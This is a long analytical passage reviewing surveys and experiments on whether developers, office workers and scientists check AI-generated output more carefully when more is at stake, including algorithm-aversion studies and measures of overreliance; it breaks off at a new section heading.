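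The figure's main limitation is that it has no comparison with prototypes. If these teams failed to understand 80% of the AI code in their prototypes, 35% in production would mean they take far more care when the stakes rise, whereas 35% in both would mean they don't adjust their care at all. Undo's result suggests that checking in production may be inadequate, but a team can take more care when the stakes are higher and still check its most important code too little.

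In a 2026 survey of 377 people by LeadDev, a publisher and events company for engineering managers, 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI code. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sponsored the survey.

If that is typical, most developers decide for themselves how much checking a piece of work needs. A written standard can require a check even when the employee personally has little to lose. It can also specify when a prototype needs a fresh review, a point that individuals are likely to miss.

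Teams without a clear standard may still check AI output. A team of four, for example, may check it carefully without writing any rules down. The phrase "consistently applied" may also have affected answers from teams that adjust their review to the stakes. A company that reviews payment code line by line and leaves demos unreviewed could be applying one standard consistently, but a respondent there might see two different levels of review and answer that the standard is inconsistent.

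### What the sponsors sell

Sonar, Undo and CodeRabbit would all gain customers if companies believed they were checking AI code too little. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) ends, just before the appendix, with a chapter about the company's own product, SonarQube, titled "The essential verification layer for AI code".

Sonar also reports that SonarQube users are 44% less likely to experience outages caused by AI-generated code. The product may have prevented some outages. But companies that buy a code-checking tool probably already care more about quality, and may have better tests and more experienced staff, so they might have had fewer outages even without it. Comparing customers with non-customers cannot separate these explanations.

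A sponsor can shape a survey's message without falsifying any numbers, by influencing which questions people answer and which results reach the headline. "Fully trust" and "always check" are demanding standards, so asking about them yields high figures for distrust and low figures for checking. Developers might skip checks mainly on code they intend to delete, which would be reassuring, but a company that sells checking has little to gain from asking about that.

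Stack Overflow, which publishes the survey, also has a commercial interest in the results, though a less obvious one. It sells human-written technical knowledge to AI companies and advertises it as a way to improve AI "performance and trust". Its chief executive used the low trust figures of 2025 to argue for a "trusted human intelligence layer", which closely resembles what the company sells. But its 2026 commentary exaggerated the growth of trust, so the direction of its mistakes can't be reliably predicted from its commercial interest.

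The best protection against commercial bias is to compare results from organisations that sell different things. Stack Overflow's and Sonar's surveys agree closely that hardly any developers have complete confidence in AI code. The surveys show no similar agreement on how much developers check in production, because they measured different things: habits before a commit, permission for agents, understanding, and written standards.

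### A question that would measure tiering

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, already collects data close to what is needed to study whether developers adjust their trust in AI to the stakes. DORA's *Survey Questions* lists what it asked for its 2025 report on AI-assisted software development. Respondents rated how much they trusted the quality of AI output at work, how much effort they put into critically evaluating an AI's response for accuracy, and how badly their organisation would suffer if the main application they worked on became unavailable.

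Combining the last two answers would show whether people who work on more critical applications say they put more effort into evaluation. That would be better evidence than a single average, but it would compare different people. Developers at a bank may check more than developers at a games studio because regulators require it or because banks hire cautious people, and each developer might still check every task equally. The outage question also covers only the harm from an application being unavailable. An application that nobody would miss for a day may hold medical records that would do great harm if they leaked.

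To measure tiering, a survey has to ask the same person about both kinds of work. It could ask:

*Think of the last piece of AI-written code you put into production, and the last piece you expected to throw away. Before you used each one, how much of it did you read, what tests did you run, and how many minutes did you spend checking it?*

Asking developers about their last piece of production code and their last piece of throwaway code makes them recall events instead of describing their usual standards, and listing particular checks avoids disputes about what "verify" means. Comparing each person's two answers would also avoid mistaking a generally cautious person for one who adjusts to the stakes. Respondents would fall into four groups, those who checked both pieces, only the production code, only the throwaway code, or neither. A question about whether developers always check puts the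 last three groups together, although the second checks more when the stakes are higher and the third does the opposite.

The survey would need to ask for minutes because the difference between tiers can be modest even when tiering is good, as in Lijo's model, and yes-or-no answers would hide it. It would also need to record the length of each piece of code. Otherwise an hour spent on a large production change would look like greater care than ten minutes on a small script, even if the developer read both at the same speed.

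Respondents could still overstate how much they check, so a company might compare a sample of answers with its records of reviews and tests. The question would also miss code that moved from experiment to regular use without the developer noticing. A developer who didn't know that a throwaway script now ran every night would honestly report that it was throwaway and had needed no check. To find such cases, a company would need to start with the software it is running now, identify which parts began as experiments, and look for any check made after other people came to depend on them.

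## Knowledge workers and scientists: which tasks they check

Surveys come closer to measuring tiering when they ask about particular pieces of work instead of general habits. Two studies did this, one with office workers in many professions and one with scientists who write code. Neither asked how much was at stake in each piece of work, but both recorded what people said they did with the AI's output and how confident they felt about it.

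### Confidence and critical thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each participant described three real tasks, which left 936 usable examples. For each task, participants said whether they had done any critical thinking and rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output.

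Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the examples, or 59%. With other measured factors equal, the odds of critical thinking were half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale. Someone with a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task would have about a 43% chance if they were one point more confident in the AI. But the odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in doing the task alone, and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output.

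A person's general trust in AI made no detectable difference once the statistical model included these task ratings. This is a reason for caution about the developer polls, because most of them covered AI output in general, and a person's overall opinion of AI may not predict much about which tasks they check.

In the checking rule, confidence in the AI is roughly a low estimate of p, the chance of a harmful error, and confidence in evaluating the output is roughly a high estimate of d, the share of errors a check would catch. Both results are therefore in the direction the rule recommends. But the model doesn't include the stakes, L, so part of the apparent effect of confidence in the AI could be an effect of low stakes. The tasks that people feel sure an AI can do are often simple, and simple tasks are often low-stakes. One participant who asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional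 said it was a simple task, so checking never came to mind.

The causation could also run the other way, since a person who checks an answer and finds a mistake will probably rate the AI lower afterwards. Lee and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation.

"Critical thinking" also covers more than verification. It included setting a clear goal before starting. It also included a teacher noticing that an AI image about hand washing had no soap dispensers and changing the prompt. Participants were asked whether they had "ever done any" critical thinking on the task, so a glance and an hour of fact-checking would both have produced a "yes".

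### The reasons people gave

Participants did mention stakes when Lee and colleagues asked them to explain their answers. Of the 319 participants, 116 said they thought critically to avoid a bad outcome. One, a pharmacist who used ChatGPT to write professional development records, double-checked them because a mistake could lead to suspension. Fifty-five participants described a task as too trivial to need critical thinking, such as writing social media posts or summarising the minutes of a meeting.

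Other reasons had little to do with consequences. Trust in the AI kept 83 participants from thinking critically, and 44 lacked time. One salesperson, who risked losing the job over a daily quota, had little time to "ponder over the result". Eleven thought checking was somebody else's job. Another 58 had trouble judging the output, often because they did not know the subject. Some accepted the AI's work by default because they doubted their own ability, including one who used it to write legal letters, where a mistake can be expensive.

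These counts are a weak measure of tiering. The researchers didn't ask about stakes, so the counts include only participants who brought them up themselves. The 116 and the 55 may also be largely different people, some generally careful and others generally relaxed. Each participant described three tasks, so asking how bad an error would have been in each would have let the researchers compare every worker's more and less important tasks.

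Microsoft Research wrote on its blog that the survey suggests people "naturally engage in more thorough evaluation" when the stakes are higher. The data support the narrower claim that many people give high stakes as a reason for thinking critically.

Studies that asked about stakes more directly also found that other factors affect how much people check. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of the chatbot users surveyed said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check answers, but the researchers concluded that people did not verify consistently. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One described becoming "more mindless" when rushing, even if the result was worse. Important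 work often has a deadline, so people can have more reason to check it but less time to do so.

### Whether habits on minor tasks carry over

Lee and colleagues accept that minor tasks may not need critical thinking, but consider it risky to reserve it for major ones. They argue that abilities fade without regular practice, and that common, minor tasks provide much of that practice. A person who checks only important work may therefore be out of practice when a check matters most. They take the idea from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that automating routine work leaves people to handle the exceptions without the practice they used to get.

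If they are right, tiering checks by stakes partly undermines itself, because each check that someone sensibly skips on minor work would lower d on later, major work. The checking rule accounts for neither this effect nor cognitive debt.

Losing practice at checking could cost enough to change which output people should check. Suppose a developer uses AI to write 200 throwaway scripts and ten production scripts a year, with the figures from the earlier examples. Reading a throwaway script takes $30 of time and prevents an average loss of $2, so it wastes $28. Suppose also that a year without reading throwaway scripts lowers the share of errors the developer catches in production code from 80% to 70%. The extra loss averages $500 per production script (0.05 × 0.1 × $100,000), or $5,000 a year. Reading all 200 throwaway scripts would waste $5,600, slightly more than the $5,000 it saved. Reading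 50 would waste only $1,400, which would be well worth it if 50 were enough to keep the developer in practice.

The ten-point drop is invented, and the survey gives no way to estimate the real one. Lee and colleagues questioned each person once, relied on their memories, and did not measure how well anyone caught errors. Their data show that some people skip critical thinking on minor tasks, but not whether those people later check major tasks less often or less well. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to check or skip minor output for some months, then plant errors in important work and count how many each group caught.

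Such a test would also need to distinguish people who miss errors because they have lost skill from people who have got out of the habit of looking. The closest evidence on skill comes from a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand secondary school students, which *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) discusses. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better in practice sessions than students who never had the tutor, but worse in a later exam taken without it. A tutor that gave hints and withheld answers did not lower exam scores. However, these students were learning the mathematics for the first time, and an experienced accountant who stops checking minor sums may lose much less skill.

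*Ascertaining Learning* also limits the worry to certain kinds of check. A person out of practice can still check work that has a quick, definite test, such as substituting a solution back into an equation. Judging an open-ended proof can take nearly as much skill as writing one, so lost practice would do more harm there.

One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed examined an AI's work at first, but became "mindless" on learning that it was "doing a good job". Another said that when very busy, they might not notice they had stopped thinking. Such accounts show the drift through familiarity described earlier, in which people check less after the AI does well, but not that this habit spreads from minor tasks to major ones. By contrast, a third interviewee described staying in control and choosing to engage less when a task did not deserve the effort. People who work this way could keep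 separate routines for separate kinds of work, as a pharmacist may skim office emails and still check every prescription.

Reading more low-stakes output might even make some people less alert. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews research suggesting that people are more likely to become complacent about monitoring a system when it is highly reliable, and that this happens to experts as well as novices. A developer who reads fifty correct scripts in a row may learn to expect no errors in the next. Practice might work better on code with planted errors, where the developer would find out which ones they had missed.

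### How scientists check generated code

Scientists often write code to explore an idea and later publish a result that depends on it. The stakes can then be high, because coding errors have forced retractions in health care and public policy research. O'Brien and colleagues adapted the format of the knowledge worker survey for researchers who program. In July and August 2025 they collected 527 accounts, each describing one use of AI, and 506 had enough detail to classify. Nearly all the accounts came from the United States, most came from universities, and about 41% came from student research assistants.

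The five most common tasks were handling data (24% of accounts), making graphs (20%), debugging (17%), mathematical or scientific computing (12%) and statistical analysis (11%). To judge the result, 53% of respondents said they ran the code, 23% inspected its output and 19% read the code itself. About 8% compared the result with a benchmark, such as a published result. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% asking another person to look.

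Running code as the only check was about three times as common in debugging as in mathematical computing or statistics.

| Task | Accounts | Reported running the code and no other check |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 88 | 31 (35%) |
| Data handling | 121 | 26 (21%) |
| Statistical analysis | 55 | 7 (13%) |
| Mathematical or scientific computing | 59 | 7 (12%) |

Of 100 respondents, 56 checked graphs by looking at the picture. That is enough if the request was to thicken a line, but a graph can look right even when its code has dropped half of the data.

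These differences seem to depend on how errors become visible. In debugging, users can see whether an error message disappears, and in mathematical work there may be a textbook answer to compare with. O'Brien and colleagues did not ask what the result was for. A respondent's graph might have been for a private look at the data, a lab meeting or a journal article. The study therefore cannot show whether scientists check more carefully when the stakes are higher, such as before they publish. O'Brien and colleagues also decline to say whether respondents checked too little.

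Some details hint at different answers. About a third of the respondents said they regularly used code review, and 29% regularly used unit tests, small automatic tests of individual parts of a program. Yet almost none mentioned either in the episode they described. They may save these checks for code they intend to share, which would be tiering. They may also have done them later, or left them out of a short written answer. But one respondent admitted that the longer they worked on a piece of code and the more complicated it got, "the less I read it". Code developed for months is usually more important than code from the first afternoon, so this researcher's checking may have fallen as the stakes rose.

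Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation had almost no correlation with the number of kinds of check they reported (r = 0.05), though their answers were short and may omit checks. That confidence correlated moderately with their confidence in the AI (r = 0.33), so a scientist who feels sure of having evaluated some code properly may partly be expressing trust in the tool that wrote it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest judging a check by whether it brings in evidence from outside the person's exchange with the AI. A hand calculation, an older program or a colleague can provide such evidence, but running the code, looking at its output or asking the AI to explain itself does not. Coding agents, which most of their respondents were not yet using, can also write and run their own tests, but those tests come from inside the exchange too.

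### Paul Sutter's void finder

The astrophysicist Paul Sutter ran into this kind of trouble in February 2026, as he describes in *AI Made Me Look Foolish. Then I Learned* (Nautilus, August 2026). More than a decade earlier, he had built VIDE, a program that searches surveys of the sky for voids, the vast empty regions between galaxies. Coding agents helped him rewrite its core over several weeks. The new version was ten times faster, could handle surveys a hundred times larger, and used a more sophisticated method to handle the gaps and ragged edges of real data. The agents also made the plots and drafted the commentary on them.

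Ten minutes into Sutter's presentation, a collaborator asked about the treatment of a survey's edges. Sutter answered easily. When the collaborator pointed and asked again, more slowly, Sutter saw that the method was wrong, along with everything that depended on it.

Retellings have altered some details. Tangermann (2026), in *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work*, a report for the news site Futurism, called the method vibe coding, and the report's web address places the talk at a conference. Sutter doesn't use the term, and he mentions only a room of collaborators, not a conference. He says he checked the agents' reasoning and that they "never once hesitated" when he did, but he doesn't say whether he read the code.

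VIDE was an established program, so the rewrite was never throwaway work. But until Sutter wrote up the results, a mistake in the new edge method could mislead only him. The write-up presented the method as working, and the talk brought that claim to people who might build on it. Plotting results and explaining them in one's own words can force a scientist to notice that something is wrong, but Sutter had the agents do much of this work just as the stakes rose.

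Before the talk, nobody had tested the edge method against anything other than the agents' own account of it. Sutter estimates that "a couple hours" with the more disciplined method he has since adopted would have caught the error. He does not describe the exact test, but one possibility is to find the voids in a simulated universe, then hide part of it behind an artificial edge and run the program again. If the program handles edges correctly, the voids it reports near the edge should match those in the full simulation to the accuracy claimed for the method. Running the old version of VIDE on the same data would have been less conclusive, because the new version was supposed to treat edges differently.

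Two hours is little compared with several weeks of work, and Sutter would have known that the results mattered. He says he skipped the test because he "never felt a flicker of doubt". In terms of the checking rule, his estimate of L may have been sound while his estimate of p was far too low. Dissanayake and colleagues found the same combination in a controlled study of 36 people working with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed faulty output when something visibly failed, but they often missed defects that caused no visible failure, and remained confident when they did.

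The incident offers limited support for the worry about habits. Sutter writes that, after long experience of AI being useful, he "lowered a guard" he had kept up throughout his career. But he denies having lost any ability, and he had stopped writing code only in January, shortly before the talk. He also saw the problem within moments once somebody pointed it out. That looks more like a change of habit than a loss of skill, and his account doesn't tie the change to minor tasks in particular. The account is also one man's recollection, in an essay that uses the story to recommend a way of working.

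The collaborator's question did work as a check, though later than Sutter would have liked, and he does not mention any published result that relied on the faulty version. Some workers check AI output just before other people see it. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) reports interviews from 2023 with 27 people in small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, who described verifying and repairing AI drafts to make them safe to send to clients. This was early in the use of chatbots, and the interviewers had no systematic record of what people actually checked. But a worker can hardly fail to notice sending a document to a client, whereas the growing importance of a script that a colleague has set to run every night is easier to miss.

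Similarly, Sutter now tests AI output, judges it and records what he did before he puts his name on it. By the checking rule, this would often be a waste of time on trivial work. But when he means to present a result, the decision to present it prompts the check, so he checks even when he feels no doubt.

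## Two experiments that raise the stakes

The studies of knowledge workers and scientists relied on people's accounts of their own tasks and did not record the stakes of each one. In two experiments, researchers set the stakes themselves and observed what people did, but the results seem to conflict. In one, people were more likely to reject a good algorithm when a failure would have grave consequences. In the other, people who believed that a wrong diagnosis could be disastrous spent longer on each case, yet followed more of the AI's mistakes.

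### Turning down the better odds

Some people prefer a human expert to an algorithm even when they know that the algorithm does better, a tendency called *algorithm aversion*. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this tendency depends on the consequences of failure. In November 2020, 143 students at Ostfalia University in Germany each read one of six scenarios in which they ran a business that provides a service to customers, and chose whether an algorithm or human experts should do the work.

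In every scenario, the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%, and the student earned €4 for a success. A card drawn from a pack of ten decided the result, with seven winning cards for the algorithm or six for the experts. Choosing the algorithm was therefore worth €2.80 on average (0.7 × €4) and choosing the experts €2.40, so refusing the algorithm cost the student an average of 40 cents.

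Students given a grave scenario were more likely to refuse the algorithm (49.3%) than those given a trivial one (29.2%). If the type of scenario made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 70 experiments (p = 0.014). Filiz and colleagues also asked the students to rate how serious a failure would be, from 0 to 10.

| Scenario | Type | Average seriousness | Refused the algorithm |
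|---|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | Grave | 9.4 | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Driving passengers | Grave | 8.9 | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Assessing criminal case files | Grave | 8.7 | 12 of 22 (55%) |
| Choosing recipes for meal boxes | Trivial | 7.9 | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| Matching people for dates | Trivial | 6.3 | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Forecasting the weather | Trivial | 5.5 | 6 of 25 (24%) |

People were less willing to use the algorithm when the decision was grave, although the researchers had reasoned that they might think harder about such decisions and be more willing to take the better odds. The researchers call this the "tragedy of algorithm aversion" because people avoid the algorithm most where avoiding it does the most harm. By their figures, refusals led to about five fewer successes per hundred services in the grave scenarios and three fewer in the trivial ones.

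This is a tragedy only if the two success rates cover everything that matters. The architects in the focus group wanted a person to be accountable for the result, and a student might want the same when someone reads a scan. In the experiment, that preference cost only 40 cents because there were no real patients. The stories varied how much other people might lose, but students always had €4 of their own money at stake.

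The choice also differs from most decisions about AI at work because the students knew both success rates. Someone who doesn't know how often a new tool fails has good reason to try it on minor jobs first. The students may have been following that habit even though they no longer needed it.

### Other differences between the scenarios

An MRI scan and a weather forecast differ in much more than how serious an error would be. According to *When it really matters* (2024), conference audiences and a reviewer objected that students may simply have disliked self-driving cars or dating platforms and paid little attention to how serious the consequences were.

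Each extra point on the seriousness rating lowered the chance of choosing the algorithm by about 3.9 percentage points. The grave scenarios were rated about 2.5 points more serious on average, which would account for a gap of roughly 10 percentage points, half the observed gap. Other features of the scenarios could explain the rest, though a rough rating scale would also make the effect of seriousness look smaller than it is.

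Filiz and colleagues tried all ten ways of dividing the six scenarios into two groups of three, and the widest gap was between the grave and the trivial scenarios. This is only weak evidence that the stakes explain the gap, because a division chosen at random had a one in ten chance of producing the widest one. The second widest gap was between scenarios where automation is already common and those where it is less common. In the first group (scans, dating and weather), 68% chose the algorithm, compared with 53% in the second (driving, case files and recipes).

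A later experiment removed most of these differences by using a single scenario. In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026), 150 students imagined managing a large company that needed outside advice on a complicated decision. They could follow a management consultant who was right 60% of the time or a computer program that was right 70% of the time, and they earned €1 if the decision succeeded. Half read that the decision would barely affect profits, and the other half that failure could threaten the company's existence.

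When little was at stake, 17.3% of students chose the consultant, compared with 30.7% when the company might collapse. The researchers had predicted this difference, and it is in the same direction as before, but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.056). The gap was larger among the 99 business students, at 11.5% compared with 36.2% (p = 0.008). The researchers suggest that these students may be more familiar with such decisions.

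Subtracting the business students from the total leaves 51 others, who chose the consultant slightly less often when the stakes were high (six of 28) than when they were low (seven of 23). These groups are too small to show that other students really respond in the opposite way, but the whole effect came from the business students. The result for all 150 is safer to use than the result for either group.

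In both experiments, students had to consider the stakes just before choosing. In the first, they rated how serious a failure would be, and in the later one, they answered a test question about what failure would do to the company. The effect of stakes may be smaller at work, where people have to notice for themselves that the stakes are high, such as when a developer's script starts to run every night.

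### Earlier findings on serious tasks

Previous findings were mixed. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants, in which people relied more on algorithms when tasks were less consequential. But its main subject is whether a task seems objective, meaning that it depends more on measurable facts than on intuition.

The type of task can matter more than its stakes. In one experiment, people saw advertisements for advice from either a person or an algorithm. For financial advice, the click rates were similar, at 1.8% for the human adviser and 1.6% for the algorithm. For dating advice, they were 2.1% and 0.5%. People avoided the algorithm for dating advice even though less was at stake than with financial advice, where a bad recommendation can cost someone their savings.

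In the first German experiment, by contrast, three quarters of the students given the dating scenario chose the algorithm. They knew its success rate, while people looking at an advertisement had to guess. Castelo and colleagues found that evidence of good performance may not persuade people when a task seems subjective, but a guaranteed 70% chance of €4 gave these students unusually clear evidence.

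A second earlier study, *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021), found that the seriousness of the consequences had almost no effect. Participants read about a man who was wrongly refused a job or a mortgage by either a person or an algorithm, with mild or severe consequences for him. The main analysis covered 709 people.

Participants found the error less acceptable when an algorithm made it than when a person did. They were also more inclined to stop using the algorithm (3.38 on a five-point scale) than to fire the person (2.44). Severity changed the difference between reactions to algorithms and reactions to people in only one minor way. Participants were less keen to train the person after a severe error than after a mild one, but equally keen to improve the algorithm in both cases.

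This conflicts less with the German experiments than it appears. Renier and colleagues asked how people judge a failure that already happened to somebody else, while the students in Germany were choosing who should do a job before anything had gone wrong. A person may want to avoid an algorithm for serious work, yet condemn its errors as strongly in minor work as in serious work.

### Diagnosing invented creatures

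Unlike these experiments, *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?* (Johnson, 2025) used a new task that let people examine an algorithm's answer before using it. Participants looked at X-rays of imaginary animals called Blockies, built from a few simple shapes. A Blocky was sick if it had at least two of four symptoms, such as a strongly bent spine or stretched arms. The task resembles medical diagnosis, but people without medical training can learn it in one session.

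Participants first practised on 20 X-rays, seeing both the AI's recommendation and the true diagnosis. They then diagnosed 40 more on their own, and afterwards diagnosed the same 40 again, in a different order, with the AI's recommendations. The AI was right about 28 of the 40. Johnson analysed the results of 52 people, 24 with low stakes and 28 with raised stakes.

| | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
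|---|---|---|
| The disease | Mild, with simple, low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive and costly treatment |
| Largest bonus | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed for part of the bonus | Above 60% | At least 75% |
| Accuracy needed for the full bonus | At least 75% | Above 90% |

The raised-stakes group also read that misdiagnosis caused the animals severe distress and saw reminders of the consequences and the bonus terms as they worked. In the end, everyone received £4.50.

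These bonus terms gave the raised-stakes group an extra reason to look for the AI's mistakes. Someone who copied every recommendation would score 70%, which would earn part of the low-stakes bonus but none of the larger one, so the raised-stakes group had to do better than the AI to earn any bonus. Participants could have worked this out, because the AI was also right 70% of the time in the practice session.

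The raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis when the AI was helping, by a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.44), although the groups had taken about equally long when working alone. But the raised-stakes group also followed more of the AI's wrong recommendations (r = 0.27). If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the raised-stakes group would have relied more on the AI's errors roughly two times in three, compared with one time in two if there were no effect.

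Stated trust did not differ significantly, with a median of 3.75 in both groups, so a survey alone would not have shown the difference in behaviour. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly either, but it is a poor test of overreliance here. The AI was wrong on only 12 X-rays, and following one more of its errors lowers a person's score by only 2.5 points out of 100.

Johnson had predicted the opposite, that higher stakes would make people more accurate and less likely to follow the AI's errors, partly because some experiments that pay for correct answers had suggested this. Johnson registered these predictions before collecting the data, so the result is unlikely to have been picked out afterwards to fit a favoured theory.

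### RAIR and RSR

A person who follows a wrong AI recommendation might have made the same mistake alone. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures that account for this. A person answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. The measures use only cases where the AI and the person's first answer disagree and one of them is right.

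*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the rate at which people switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the rate at which people kept the right answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose that a participant's first answers to Johnson's 40 X-rays compare with the AI's as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
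|---|---|---|
| Participant right at first | 18 | 8 |
| Participant wrong at first | 10 | 4 |

Suppose the participant accepts the AI's correction in 6 of the 10 cases (an RAIR of 60%) and resists its error in 6 of the 8 cases (an RSR of 75%). If the participant also keeps every answer the AI agrees with, the final score is 30 out of 40, or 75%. This beats both the participant alone (65%) and the AI alone (70%), so it meets Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance.

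Both numbers are necessary because someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues on spotting fake hotel reviews, people who received advice without explanations had a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 72%. They mostly kept their first answers, so they avoided many of the AI's errors but also missed many of its corrections.

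Johnson's main result uses a different measure, the share of all 12 wrong recommendations after which the person still gave the right diagnosis. The participant in the example scores 6 of 12, or 50%, on this measure, compared with an RSR of 75%. The scores differ because RSR leaves out the four X-rays that the participant and the AI both misread. Including them makes sense for measuring how many of the AI's errors go uncorrected, but the score then reflects both a lack of skill and a willingness to follow the AI.

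RSR also has weaknesses in an experiment like this. In the example, it rests on only 8 X-rays, so one decision changes it by 12.5 percentage points. The participant may also have guessed the first answer, which came from an earlier round. Someone who guesses right in one round and wrong in the next would appear to have given in to the AI, even if they ignored it both times.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists RAIR and RSR among the three main ways of measuring appropriate reliance, but notes that research on whether such measures are valid across fields is limited. RAIR and RSR also give every error the same weight. A doctor who resists nine wrong recommendations about sprained ankles and accepts a wrong one about a heart attack has an RSR of 90%. To study tiering, a researcher would have to calculate the measures separately for minor and serious cases.

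### How strong the evidence of overreliance is

The difference in overreliance is barely statistically significant. If Johnson calculated r in the usual way for this kind of test, an r of 0.27 with 52 people gives a p-value very close to 0.05, the conventional limit. If the stakes made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in about 1 in 20 experiments.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size reported, an experiment would need roughly 100 people, about twice as many as Johnson analysed. Small experiments that find a significant effect also tend to exaggerate it. The longer decision times are uncertain too. Johnson reports them as significant, but by a simple calculation, a difference of at least 0.44 standard deviations between groups of 24 and 28 would appear by chance about one time in eight.

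With so few people, random assignment can leave groups that differ from the start. Before learning about the task, the group that would face raised stakes rated their knowledge of machine learning lower (3.48 against 3.89 on a five-point scale) and were slightly more inclined to trust AI (3.96 against 3.74). In standard deviations, the gap in self-rated knowledge is about as large as the later gap in decision time. People who know less about machine learning might follow its recommendations more readily regardless of the stakes.

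Johnson also excluded seven of the 60 people recruited because they finished too quickly to have read the tutorial properly, and lost one person's data. If the 60 were split evenly, these losses removed six people from the low-stakes group and two from the other. The low-stakes group might then have looked more careful partly because it had lost more of its careless members.

A more basic problem is that participants may not have felt the stakes were higher. When Johnson asked how important it was to diagnose accurately, the median answer was 5 in both groups (p = 0.69). If this scale stopped at 5, as others in the study did, at least half of each group gave the top rating, leaving little room for a difference. Johnson takes the raised-stakes group's longer decision times as a sign that they cared more, but those times are weak evidence, and people also slow down when confused or anxious.

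Even if the stakes did have an effect, the experiment cannot show which part of the change caused it, because the story, the bonus and the accuracy threshold all changed at once. A life-threatening disease might make people want to share responsibility with the AI. A 90% target might make them doubt their own judgement, as some of the knowledge workers did when they accepted the AI's work by default. A larger bonus with the old threshold might have had neither effect.

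The result is therefore a reason to doubt that high stakes automatically make people better at catching an AI's errors, but it is too weak to show that high stakes make people worse at it.

### Choosing AI and scrutinising its output

The German students decided whether to use an algorithm, and could not inspect its work. Johnson's participants received recommendations whether or not they wanted them, and could only decide which to follow. Higher stakes could easily make people use AI less without making them check it better. For example, a hospital manager might prefer doctors to software for reading scans, while a doctor who sees the software's reading might look at it for longer and still miss its mistakes.

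The evidence from software development fits this distinction. Developers in the surveys avoided using AI for important decisions and production systems, much as the students avoided using the algorithm for scans and court files. The developer who read every line of a program in an unfamiliar language was more like Johnson's participants, who did not catch more errors by taking longer.

A company that counts only its AI's errors could wrongly conclude from this pattern that it does better on important tasks. Suppose it has 100 tasks, an AI that fails at 30% of them and experts who fail at 40%, and that it reviews only the AI's work. When the tasks are minor, it gives 70 to the AI, and reviewers catch half of the AI's errors. When they are important, it gives only 50 to the AI, and reviewers take longer but catch only 40% of its errors. On average, the number of AI errors that reviewers miss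 falls from 10.5 to 9, but the total number of uncaught errors, including the experts', rises from 22.5 to 29.

| | Minor tasks | Important tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that get through | 10.5 | 9 |
| Expert errors | 12 | 20 |
| All errors | 22.5 | 29 |

On the important tasks, the company makes more errors in total, and its reviewers catch a smaller share of the AI's errors. It still appears to be handling AI more carefully there, because fewer AI errors get through. The review figures are invented, and the result would reverse if the experts were much better than the AI, as they still are at some tasks. But the company cannot tell which situation it is in from the number of AI errors alone.

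Filiz and colleagues suggest that companies could increase the use of medical and investment algorithms by describing them neutrally, without mentioning general risks unnecessarily. That might help if people were only choosing between an algorithm and a less accurate expert. But if they also had to check the algorithm's output, playing down the risks could remove their reason to check it carefully.

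Older research on automation gives some support to both sides of the distinction. In a simulated military task, 126 people had to choose the safest route for a convoy after getting conflicting information from an automated tool and a person. The more risk they perceived, the more they trusted the human adviser. This resembles the students' preference for human experts in grave scenarios, but the finding is about trust, which people do not always act on.

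In a 2020 experiment, Sato and colleagues told one group working with an automated aid that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly. These participants felt substantially more at risk than the others, whereas it is uncertain whether the higher stakes in Johnson's experiment had that effect. But on the whole they performed no better, divided their attention no differently and reported no less trust. When the workload was high, they reported slightly more trust in the aid. This somewhat supports the view that raising the stakes does little to increase scrutiny, although having to repeat an experiment is only a minor penalty.

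The explanation still needs a direct test, because the German experiments and Johnson's differ in other ways. The students in Germany made a single choice knowing the exact odds, while Johnson's participants made 40 diagnoses and had to judge their own ability. One experiment could measure both whether people ask for an AI's advice and how well they check it. Before the task, researchers would ask people, under low or high stakes, whether they wanted the advice. They would then have to give it to a random half of them regardless of their answer. Otherwise the people who checked the AI under high stakes would mostly be those who trusted it enough to ask for its advice, and they could miss errors more because of that trust than because of the stakes.

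## Experiments that pay people to be right

In Johnson's small experiment, people overrelied on AI more when the stakes were higher. Two larger sets of experiments from 2026 suggest the opposite. When people were paid for correct answers, they used a chatbot's advice more sensibly, but they still often followed wrong advice.

### Film questions that the AI got wrong

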